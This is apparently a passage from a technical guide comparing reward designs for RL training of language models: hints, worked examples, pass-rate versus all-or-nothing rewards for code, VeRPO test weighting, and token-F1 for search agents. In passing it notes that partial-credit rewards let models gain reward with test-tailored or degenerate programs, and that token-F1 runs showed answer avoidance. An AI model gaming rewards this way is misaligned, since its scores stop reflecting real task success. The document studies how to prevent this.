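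Qu and colleagues had more success with hints. As a hint, they gave the model the shortest opening of a human-written solution that led to at least one correct answer, and they trained it on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. When tested without hints, the model's pass@8 on the hard problems was about 13% higher than with the mixtures of easy and hard problems. The reward stayed the same, but the method needs a written solution for each hard problem.

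*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard mathematics problems in formats that are easier to answer than open questions. It uses problems that the model failed in all 64 attempts, and on which plain GRPO gave little or no improvement. Accuracy rose in the easier formats, and fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers also raised accuracy on the original questions. The method does not require written solutions, but the answers may be easier to guess in the easier formats.

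A more common approach is to train on complete worked examples before reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues had a much larger model attempt each of 3,200 tasks once, kept the successful attempts and trained smaller models to imitate them. They tested the models on repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) and on answering research questions by searching documents (BrowseComp-Plus).

| Model and benchmark | Start | GRPO only | Examples only | Examples, then GRPO |
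|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, software | 11.2% | 15.9% | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, research | 16.4% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, software | 53.2% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, research | 42.5% | 46.2% | 48.2% | 49.4% |

Examples helped most where the model started weakest, adding 8.5 points to GRPO in the first row and 1.5 in the third. The comparison used the same tasks for each method but not the same amount of computing. Collecting a full demonstration for every task meant that the examples required the most calls to the larger model. The source of the examples may also matter. When Qu and colleagues trained on human-written mathematics solutions, the model either memorised them, which left little variety for reinforcement learning to use, or stopped producing reliable solutions in any style.

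Hou and colleagues also developed SPLICE, which uses fewer resources to help when every attempt in a group fails. The larger model picks a point in one failed attempt and writes three short continuations from there. The model being trained then tries to finish the task three times from each continuation, and learns to imitate the continuations that led to success. On software tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model had initially failed, it later solved 8.1% with GRPO alone and 18.9% with SPLICE. SPLICE also scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher than training on examples followed by GRPO in all four comparisons. SPLICE needs a stronger model during training and an environment that can resume from the middle of an attempt.

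For code, a designer could also replace the terminal reward with a reward for each test passed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that this leaves far fewer zero-advantage groups but can lower final accuracy.

### Predicting the share of useful groups

The remedy depends on how success rates vary across tasks, which an average can hide. Hou and colleagues divided their 3,200 software tasks by difficulty. The starting 8-billion-parameter model solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of the 1,087 medium tasks and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones. Applying the formula to the overall average of about 11% predicts that 84% of groups of 16 would be useful, but applying it to each category separately gives about 5%. Averaging first always overstates the useful share when success rates differ, because tasks the model always solves and tasks it never solves give no signal, but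 together they average to a rate that would. GRPO alone still raised this model's success rate on the hard tasks to 6.4%, so learning can happen even with few useful groups.

A designer can make the same prediction before training by sampling, say, 200 tasks at random and running 64 rollouts on each. The temperature, length limit, tools and checker should be those planned for training. This takes 12,800 rollouts, as many as 25 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. If $c$ of the $n$ rollouts for a task succeed, the estimated chance that a group of $G$ is useful is

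$$\hat u = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{G} + \binom{c}{G}}{\binom{n}{G}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $G$ drawn from the $n$ rollouts that contain only failures or only successes. With 64 rollouts and groups of 16, $\hat u$ is 25% for one success, 44% for two and over 99% for sixteen. The average of $\hat u$ over the sampled tasks is the predicted share of useful groups.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 tasks have no successes, 40 have one, 40 have sixteen and 20 have all 64. The predicted share of groups that contribute to the update is $(40 \times 0.25 + 40 \times 0.995)/200$, or about 25%, which is about eight groups in a batch of 32 tasks. Dynamic sampling would have to draw about four groups for each one it kept, and most of the kept groups would come from the 40 tasks that the model already solves a quarter of the time.

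A task that fails all 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence, so some of these tasks may produce successes with more sampling. Others may fail because the checker rejects correct answers or because the length limit cuts attempts short. Qu and colleagues used a limit of 32,000 tokens in their tests for this second reason, and found that models often learn to shorten their reasoning on such problems without special help. If the remaining tasks still show no success after several hundred attempts, larger groups are a poor use of compute, and related easier tasks, hints or worked examples are better options.

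The prediction applies only to the starting model, so the training program should log the shares of all-failed and all-correct groups at every step. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly tracks the share of tasks with at least one correct rollout. That figure doesn't separate out the tasks that the model has mastered, which also stop contributing to training. If the share of all-correct groups rises, the dataset needs harder tasks, but if the share of all-failed groups stays high, the model needs help with the hard tasks already there.

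## Deciding whether code that passes some tests earns partial credit

Even when every program in a group fails, some usually pass more tests than others, and a pass-rate reward turns that difference into a training signal. But it also changes the goal of training, because the kind of program with the highest average pass rate isn't always the kind most likely to be correct.

### Average pass rate and the chance of a correct program

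Suppose a model can approach a task in two styles. Style A always passes 84% of the tests. Style B passes all of the tests 60% of the time and only 20% of the tests the rest of the time.

| Style | Average pass-rate reward | Average terminal reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.60 |

Style A never produces a working program but earns more under the pass-rate reward. In a group of ten rollouts, five in each style, where three of the style B programs pass every test, the mean pass rate is 0.76. Before any rescaling, each style A program has an advantage of +0.08, each correct program +0.24 and each failed style B program −0.56. The advantages total +0.40 for style A and −0.40 for style B, so the update makes style A more common. With a terminal reward, the totals are −1.5 for style A and +1.5 for style B.

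Style B would have to solve the task more than 80% of the time to earn more than style A under the pass-rate reward. A designer could add a bonus $\lambda$ for passing every test, which raises style B's average to $0.68 + 0.6\lambda$. A bonus of 0.27 is enough to put style B ahead. Harder tasks require a much larger bonus. If style B solved the task only 5% of the time and passed no tests otherwise, the bonus would have to be about 16.

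### When extra rewards leave the goal unchanged

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it is much older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ should have the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. Any behaviour that is best with an extra reward of this form is also best without it. An extra reward of any other form changes the best behaviour in at least one environment. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards without this form. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture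 slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) writes that training on an arbitrarily modified reward and then returning to the original task works "with varying results".

Suppose a coding agent writes three drafts that pass 3, 8 and 10 of ten tests. If the potential is the pass rate of the current draft and $\gamma = 1$, the drafts earn extra rewards of +0.3, +0.5 and +0.2. A finished task must have a potential of zero, so submitting the third draft adds −1.0 and the extra rewards sum to zero. An agent that submits the second draft instead earns 0.8 and then loses 0.8, so the two agents' total rewards can differ only through the terminal reward.

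GRPO and RLOO usually give a whole rollout a single advantage. All rollouts for a task start from the same prompt, so a shaping reward that meets the condition adds the same total to each of them, and subtracting the baseline removes it. The guarantee is useful only if the training program gives separate credit to individual drafts or steps.

A pass-rate reward gives credit for the finished program and never subtracts it later, so the theorem doesn't apply. That alone doesn't make the reward harmful, because a model that could always write a fully correct program would score 1 under either reward, and the best possible behaviour is therefore the same. Styles A and B conflict because neither is perfect, as is normal during training. Experiments are needed to determine whether this matters in practice.

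### Early graded rewards for code

Graded scores for code go back at least to 2022. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) describes a 2022 method that rewarded programs that compiled and penalised the rest. *CodeRL* (2022) also used unit tests. It scored programs that did not compile lowest, followed by those that crashed, those that ran but failed a test, and those that passed every test. With these scores, its programs had fewer compilation errors but still often crashed.

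*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used a similar tiered reward. A program earned 0.2 for valid syntax, rising to 0.4 if it ran without an error and 0.6 if it also printed anything. The remaining 0.4 was awarded in proportion to the share of tests passed. They chose this scheme because about a quarter of the failures in their benchmark runs printed nothing, often when the program computed a value but never output it. But a program that prints nonsense gets 0.6, the same as the average reward for an approach that solves the task half the time and crashes otherwise.

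Sijwali and Saha's trial of this reward was too small to be conclusive. They tested each model on 20 prompts, and the best one passed at least one test on a single prompt. Two of the three models trained with reinforcement learning wrote valid syntax less often than the model they started from, and the trial did not include a run with a terminal reward for comparison. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) also did not include one in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*. Their reward combined test results with scores for syntax and style, and it raised a small model from 46.0% to 65.3% on basic Python problems, but they compared it only with the untrained model.

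### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues ran the missing comparison, changing only the reward. They trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 3,521 training problems and 403 test problems came from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. Every run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Each batch of rollouts came from the current model and was used for only one update, so outdated rollouts could not affect the comparison. The table gives percentages of the test problems.

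| Model and method | Pass@1, terminal | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, terminal | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass@1 was almost the same with the terminal and pass-rate rewards in three of the four comparisons, and 2.2 points higher with the terminal reward in the fourth. Pass@16 was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four.

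Two percentage points on this test set is about eight problems. In the first comparison, the model trained with the terminal reward solved 15 test problems that the other model missed, and missed 8 that the other model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The paper gives one result per configuration and no measure of variation between runs. The four comparisons agree on pass@16, but they share test problems. So the study is stronger evidence that the pass-rate reward brought no lasting benefit than that it did harm.

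The pass-rate reward did not help the model solve harder problems either. On the training set, the two models from the first comparison solved the same 2,650 problems and failed the same 774. They differed on only 97, and each model solved about half of those.

With GRPO, the pass-rate reward produced faster learning at first, but the lead faded later in training. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose fifteen programs in a group pass 70% of the tests and one passes 80%. GRPO gives that one program an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would give one correct program among fifteen that pass no tests. RLOO gives +0.10 in the first case and +1.00 in the second. GRPO therefore learns quickly from small differences in pass rate, whether or not they lead to a correct program.

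### Why partial passes gave weak guidance

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass all the tests or none, which would mean a pass rate adds little information. In groups with any difference in score, 47.2% of the programs scored strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of the groups contained at least three different pass rates. Since the pass rates did add information, they examined the direction in which rewarding them moved the model.

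They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and looked for problems on which all 16 rollouts failed at least one test. For each problem they sought a correct reference program written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which left 392 problems. They then applied one small GRPO update from the 16 failed programs and measured how it changed the probability of the reference program:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y_{\text{full}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{full}} \mid x)$$

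Here $y_{\text{full}}$ is the reference program, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the update. A positive $\Delta$ means the update made this correct program more likely. The values of $\Delta$ clustered tightly around zero. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the reference program to the group and scored it 1, $\Delta$ became clearly positive under both the pass-rate reward and the terminal reward.

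The second result mainly confirms that the probe can detect a useful update, since training on a near-copy of a program should make that program more likely. The first result is more informative, but a problem can have many correct solutions, and an update might move the model towards one that differs from DeepSeek-R1's. A single step also can't show the cumulative effect of hundreds. And a terminal reward produces no update from such a group, so on this measure the pass-rate reward was nearly useless but no worse than the terminal reward.

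Li and colleagues repeated the probe with one program at a time for 20 randomly chosen problems. The updates from individual programs were larger than their sum. In many groups, some updates made the reference more likely and others made it less likely, so they largely cancelled.

For example, one task was to return, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One attempt relied on dividing very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to a correct method and easier to turn into a solution, but it had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward gave the slow program the larger advantage.

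To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the reference. They grouped the failures into helpful ones, which a small repair could fix, and harmful ones, which used a different core algorithm, were too slow or were tailored to the tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 problems. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

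The share of reversals is the more reliable of the two figures. Across two judge models and four versions of the instructions, it stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, while the share of problems with conflicting signs ranged from 21.5% to 57.4%. The highest value came from the original instructions, which included each program's pass rate. Removing the pass rates reduced it to 41.9%. The judge also counted any different core algorithm as harmful, even if further work could have made it correct.

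A reversal rate of about a third also means that on most problems the best helpful program scored at least as well as the best harmful one. Pass rate gives some indication of how close a program is to a solution, but it is often wrong.

The probe covered only groups without a correct program. In a group that has one, a pass-rate reward can weaken a signal that was already good. Suppose one program passes every test, seven pass 84% of the tests and eight pass 20%. The mean reward is 0.53, so the correct program has an advantage of +0.47, and the seven that pass 84% have +0.31 each, or +2.17 together. With a terminal reward, all the positive weight goes to the correct program.

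### Giving harder tests more weight

Many test suites consist mostly of easy tests. Wang and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems, counting a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were easy before training, and tests of medium difficulty became easier as training went on. The share of easy tests can be even higher in software repair. If the 473 tests in Hou and colleagues' division-by-zero example were the whole suite, the failed repair would pass 99.8% of them, and an agent that changed nothing would pass 99.6%.

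Xiaomi trained *MiMo* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with a reward based on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks. The developers had several models attempt each problem, then grouped the tests into difficulty levels by how often programs passed them. In the strict version of the reward, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier ones. In the soft version, each test a program passes earns an equal share of its level's points.

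Suppose a problem has six easy tests, three medium tests and one hard test, and the levels are worth 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A program that fails only one medium test earns 0.3 under the strict version and 0.9 under the soft one. In both versions, adding easy tests doesn't increase the total points available for them. *MiMo* compares the two versions with an all-or-nothing reward in a plot but gives no scores in its text, so the size of any benefit is hard to judge.

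Li and colleagues tried a reward of this kind in their controlled study. They ranked each problem's tests by how often three models passed them, labelled the lowest third hard and the highest third easy, and gave the hard tests more weight. Training with this reward gave 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16, no better than the plain pass rate and below the terminal reward on both measures. They call their version an approximation because important details of MiMo's reward are not public.

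### VeRPO's correction for many similar tests

Wang and colleagues had more success with a method they call VeRPO. It scores a program by adding up the weights of the tests it passes, and sets the weight of test $j$ to

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\alpha\rho_j)}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho_j - \rho_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$\rho_j$ is the share of programs in the current group that pass test $j$. The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, and $\alpha$, set to 2, controls how much more. Dividing by $\hat N(\rho_j)$, a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate, means that a hundred tests of the same difficulty together get roughly the weight of one test. $\sigma$ sets how similar the pass rates have to be, and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

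Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 easy tests that 95% of programs pass and 10 hard tests that 20% pass. Program C passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program D passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Scoring rule | Program C | Program D | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.9 | 15.6 |
| Weights for difficulty, divided by the count | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

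Under the first two rules, C scores higher than D, and both fall below the mean. Only the third rule gives a positive advantage to the program that passes hard tests.

Easy tests cause trouble because some programs fail a few of them, and those failures can outweigh progress on a hard test. The paper attributes the problem to easy tests inflating the group's average score, but this is incomplete, because any credit that all the programs earn disappears when the training program subtracts the mean. In the paper's second example, a program passes the only hard test and 90 of the 100 easy ones, while the average program passes 95 easy ones. With difficulty weights alone, the program gains 0.54 relative to the mean on the hard test and loses 0.75 on the five extra easy failures, so its advantage is −0.21. Dividing by the number of tests at each difficulty reduces that loss to less than 0.01,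 and the advantage becomes +0.53.

Program D may not be closer to a correct solution than program C, because D fails half the easy tests and a program with one small bug might have test results like C's. The weighting assumes that progress on hard tests is worth more, and the formula includes no check on that assumption.

VeRPO also gives a reward of 1 for passing the whole test suite. In the multi-turn version, where the model sees its test results and can make up to four attempts, each extra attempt reduces this reward by 5%. VeRPO computes one advantage from the whole-suite reward and another from the weighted tests, adds the two, and does not divide by the standard deviation.

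Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 7,400 TACO problems, with 10 rollouts per problem. VeRPO's average pass@1 across the benchmarks was higher than that of GRPO with a terminal reward, by 1.26 points with single attempts and 3.12 points with multiple attempts. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on problems from the competition site Codeforces, where VeRPO scored 40.44% and GRPO scored 31.61%. However, the paper's description of its training curves has GRPO at about 34% on Codeforces by the end of training, which would make the gap closer to 6 points.

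Removing parts of the method shows which parts produced the Codeforces gain. GRPO with a terminal reward scored 31.61% when given multiple attempts.

| Partial credit | Without the all-tests reward | With the all-tests reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68 |
| Pass rate | 29.41 | 35.75 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 35.23 | 35.11 |
| Weights for difficulty, divided by the count | 37.62 | 40.44 |

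The version with no partial credit beat GRPO by about 3 points, so roughly a third of the gain came from other changes, such as the discount for extra attempts. Adding a plain pass rate to the all-tests reward raised the score by about 1 more point, and adding the full weighting raised it by almost 6. Without the all-tests reward, a plain pass rate did worse than the terminal reward. The paper's text says the difficulty weights alone also did worse than the terminal reward, but the Codeforces score it reports for them is higher. Restoring division by the standard deviation lowered the full method's score to 38.05%.

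The differences were smaller on the other benchmarks, where the full weighting scored 0.9 to 2.4 points higher than the version without partial credit. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored an average of 3.5 points higher than it did with GRPO. The extra calculation took 0.10 seconds per step, less than 0.02% of the training time.

### Why weighting helped in only one of the studies

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The study by Li and colleagues used single attempts, where VeRPO's average gain was only 1.26 points. Most of VeRPO's benefit appeared when the model could revise its program after seeing test results. In that setting, each draft gets its own partial-credit score, so training can reinforce a good draft separately from the rest of the rollout.

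The two studies also weighted tests differently. Li and colleagues divided each problem's tests into thirds by difficulty and gave extra weight to the hardest third. If 90% of a problem's tests are easy, so are at least 70% of the tests in that third. VeRPO compares the pass rates themselves, so a few hard tests keep their influence. It also recalculates the weights for every group, whereas Li and colleagues fixed them before training, when some tests were harder for the model than they later became.

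VeRPO's reward for passing every test may also explain why its results differ from those of Li and colleagues, who used the weighted tests as the whole reward. VeRPO's Codeforces score dropped by almost 3 points when it used only the weighted tests. Li and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which lowered VeRPO's score by about 2 points.

These results don't establish the cause, because none of the studies tested both weightings on the same model and problems. Wang and colleagues also report only pass@1, whereas the pass-rate reward's clearest weakness in the other study was in pass@16. VeRPO might raise the single-attempt score but still reduce the range of problems the model can solve in sixteen attempts.

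### Starting with pass rate and then switching

Partial credit had its largest effect when used temporarily. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called DELTA, which includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game. The model has to write a small program that reads a strip of coloured tape and accepts or rejects it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each.

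They compared three ways of training on the family's 742 training puzzles:

- With the terminal reward alone, the model learned nothing, because no group contained a success.
- With the pass-rate reward alone, the score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test.
- With a period of pass-rate training followed by the terminal reward, the model stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. It then improved abruptly and ended up solving the whole family.

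The first period only had to produce an occasional correct program. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, so even a 0.1% success rate would produce a correct program for the terminal reward to reinforce in most steps. The plateau under pass rate alone is consistent with the conflict between styles A and B. On puzzles that ask for acceptance or rejection, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is correct. Improving that program may first require failing some of those tests.

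The method did not work on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, where the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Instead of using partial credit, training first on a related family, about matching patterns of colours, also led to near-complete success on the original family. Training first on a family of similar difficulty, about interpreting colours as binary numbers, did not help. This fits the earlier evidence that easier tasks help when they share the skill the hard ones need.

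Li and colleagues also tested switching from the pass rate to the terminal reward after the first 256 of 768 steps. This achieved 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, practically the same as using the terminal reward throughout (40.6% and 57.6%). The starting conditions explain much of the difference from DELTA. Training with the terminal reward produced a model that solved about 77% of the training problems at least once, so a warm-up could add little. The DELTA puzzles in a family also share one method, so a model that discovers it on one puzzle can use it on hundreds of others, whereas in a mixed dataset a rare success on one problem may not help with other problems.

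Sun and colleagues report that a short warm-up also made training faster and smoother when the model started with a small but non-zero success rate, though it wasn't essential in such cases. They trained the same model with only a terminal reward on programs that simulate bouncing balls, some of which it could already write correctly. The reward stayed near zero for about 200 steps and then jumped to around 0.7.

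### When partial credit is worth trying

A terminal reward is the better default when a reasonable share of groups already contains both correct and wrong programs. The controlled study found no lasting advantage from a pass-rate reward in that situation. A pass-rate reward also makes it easier to earn reward by cheating.

Partial credit is most useful on a set of related problems where almost every group of sampled programs contains no correct solution, but the programs pass different numbers of tests. The DELTA results favour using it briefly in this case. The designer should log the full-pass rate separately from the reward and switch to the terminal reward once correct programs appear regularly. If the share of tests passed levels off without any correct programs, more steps with the same reward are unlikely to help, and it is better to try hints, worked examples or easier versions of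 the task.

Before training, the designer can check the tests by scoring an empty program, a program that always returns the same value and, for a repair task, the unchanged repository. All of these should score close to zero. If they don't, the designer can remove redundant tests or limit the total credit for each difficulty level, as MiMo does. A reviewer can also read the failed programs from 20 or 30 groups and mark which ones a small repair would fix. If programs that need a complete rewrite often score higher than those, rewarding the pass rate will steer the model towards programs that are further from a correct solution.

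The evidence for permanent partial credit is strongest in tasks where the model revises a program over several attempts. VeRPO, including its all-tests reward, is the obvious starting point, but its results come from one research group and from competition-style problems. Li and colleagues also tested only competition-style Python, leaving repository-scale software work untested. A designer who tries partial credit in either setting should also train a model with the terminal reward for the same number of steps, then compare the two models' shares of fully correct programs on unseen problems, at both pass@1 and pass@k for a larger k.

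## Deciding on partial credit for near-miss answers

A designer can give partial credit for a short answer by measuring how close it is to the reference, in words or, for mathematics, in numerical value. These questions have no test suite, so the fraction of tests passed can't be used. Most experiments with word overlap involve search agents, models that look up documents before they answer. The results of these experiments conflict on whether partial credit helps.

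### Exact match and word overlap

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, use the question of who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. The agent has to find the year, 1812, and then the president, James Madison. An exact-match reward is 1 if the answer and the reference are identical once the checker has ignored capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Token-F1 counts shared words instead:

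$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{words shared}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

Suppose a group of five rollouts gives these answers:

| Answer | Exact match | Token-F1 | GRPO advantage under token-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President James Madison | 0 | 0.80 | +1.21 |
| Madison | 0 | 0.67 | +0.82 |
| James Monroe | 0 | 0.50 | +0.32 |
| Thomas Jefferson | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |
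| No answer | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |

With exact match, this is a zero-advantage group, even though two of the answers are right. Token-F1 reinforces both, but it also reinforces James Monroe, who took office five years later. It also gives partial credit to wrong dates. If the reference is "20 June 1837", the answer "20 June 1873" scores 0.67.

Switching from exact match to token-F1 gives credit to some correct answers that exact match rejects, but it also gives partial credit to some wrong answers. An experiment that compares only these two rewards can't separate the two effects.

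### Three rewards for a small search agent

Early search agents differed in whether their training reward gave partial credit. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only exact matches, and left out a format reward because its model already kept to the required structure. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used token-F1 with a floor, so an answer that shared no words with the reference still scored 0.1 if the rollout followed the format rule, and 0 if it didn't.

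In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared exact match, plain token-F1 and token-F1 with the 0.1 floor. They trained the 800-million-parameter model Qwen3.5-0.8B using GRPO with five rollouts per group. The training questions came from MuSiQue, where each question requires two to four linked facts. The model could search Wikipedia and had up to ten turns and 8,192 tokens per attempt.

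They trained with each reward using three random seeds, which set the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts. They then tested the saved checkpoints on 51,713 questions from seven collections, six of which were not used in training. Some runs were longer than others, so the main comparison uses the best checkpoint from the first 180 steps of each run. The table gives the average share of exact matches, which was 0.092 before training.

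| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Token-F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

Every run improved greatly on the untrained model. The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the test measured exact matches. It also came last on average when the researchers scored the answers by token-F1 or by whether they contained the reference answer. Which of the two token-F1 rewards did better depended on the seed, so the floor had no clear effect on accuracy.

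If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last with all three seeds one time in 27 (p ≈ 0.037). This figure applies only if the researchers singled out exact match beforehand. They had chosen it as the reward to test, but had not registered a prediction that it would lose. The chance that the same reward, whichever it was, would come last with all three seeds is one in nine.

The ranking also depends on the length of training. The runs with seed 44 continued to step 310, where exact match reached 0.318. This was higher than the floored run's 0.309 but lower than plain token-F1's 0.352, the best result in the study. Exact match may partly be a slower reward to learn from rather than a worse one.

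### Unfinished attempts

On the four test collections that require several linked facts, 22.8% of rollouts from the exact-match models ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for plain token-F1 and 5.0% for token-F1 with the floor. When they did finish, the exact-match models were no worse than the others. After two searches, the number that gave the best results, they were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for plain token-F1 and 34.1% for token-F1 with the floor. Each set of models failed to finish different questions, so these percentages cover different questions for each reward, but they suggest that most of the exact-match models' deficit came from unfinished attempts.

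Jayadas and colleagues propose that exact match produced too many zero-advantage groups, in which every rollout gets the same score and the model gets no training signal. They could not test this directly because they did not log the spread of scores within groups, but the early match rate makes it plausible. About 4.6% of rollouts were exact matches early in training, and at that average rate, at least 79% of groups of five would give no signal. The exact-match runs also had the smallest gradients with every seed. The researchers note that larger groups might have solved the problem without partial credit.

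A more specific explanation is that token-F1 teaches the model to finish its answers. At the start of training, 72–75% of rollouts gave no valid answer, nearly always because they hit the token limit. Under exact match, a finished wrong answer scores the same as an unfinished attempt. Under token-F1, a finished answer often scores more because it shares at least one word with the reference. By the end of training, the limit still cut off 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% of rollouts in the three exact-match runs, compared with about 1% in every token-F1 run. The study did not test an exact-match reward with the same 0.1 floor, which would help to show whether the model needed credit for overlapping words or only for finishing.

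The researchers acknowledge other limits. They trained one model on one dataset for 180 steps, only about 58% of a pass through the data, and several runs were still improving when they stopped. They also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report its score, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unevenly. They consider only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and plain token-F1 with seed 44 clearly larger than this inflation.

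### Misleading training rewards and weak prompts

The floor makes the training curves hard to compare. These figures come from the training logs for seed 44:

| Reward | Average reward at the start | Highest average reward | Highest share of exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.045 | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| Token-F1 | 0.072 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Token-F1 with floor | 0.113 | 0.358 | 20.5% |

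At the start, all three runs had almost the same share of exact matches, yet the floored reward was 2.5 times the exact-match reward. The floored reward also reached the highest peak, although its run had the lowest peak share of exact matches. The floor raises the reward by giving 0.1 to a well-formed answer that is entirely wrong. A model that always gave such answers would average 0.1, as would a model that answered one question in ten exactly and never finished the rest. A designer who compares rewards should therefore log one common measure, such as the share of exact matches, in every run.

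The prompt also had a large effect. Jayadas and colleagues replaced a long default prompt with a minimal one, which raised the untrained model's share of exact matches 6.6-fold. Choosing the best of twelve further variants raised it roughly another 1.7-fold. The best training run then achieved a 3.8-fold gain from there. Ratios can look large when the starting score is close to zero, but if the researchers had begun training with the long prompt, they could have credited reinforcement learning with gains available from rewording the instructions. All nine runs used the same prompt, so it doesn't explain the differences between the rewards.

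### Answer avoidance under token-F1

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found that a token-F1 reward worked less well than an exact-match reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in the Search-R1 set-up, using PPO for 600 steps. The larger model reached 42.2% exact matches with the exact-match reward and 39.1% with token-F1. The smaller one reached 29.7% and 28.8%, respectively. The exact-match reward also led to higher token-F1 scores.

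The token-F1 runs were unstable. When the average score dropped sharply, so did the share of rollouts that gave an answer, while accuracy among the remaining answers hardly changed. The models had stopped answering, which the paper calls answer avoidance. The paper attributes this to missing and wrong answers both scoring 0, so a model loses nothing by not answering.

That explanation is incomplete, because a missing answer and a wrong answer both score 0 under exact match too. Token-F1 rewards more answers, so it should encourage answering, as it seems to have done for the 0.8-billion-parameter model. It remains unclear why the collapse happened with token-F1.

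Whatever the cause, small penalties stopped it. Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the score of a rollout that made no search and 0.1 from one that gave no answer. With these penalties, token-F1 scored 42.9% on the larger model and 32.1% on the smaller one, higher than exact match on both. They did not try exact match with the same penalties, so the comparison doesn't show whether token-F1 or the penalties caused the lead. The lead on the larger model is only 0.7 points, and they reported only one result per configuration.

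### A looser all-or-nothing reward

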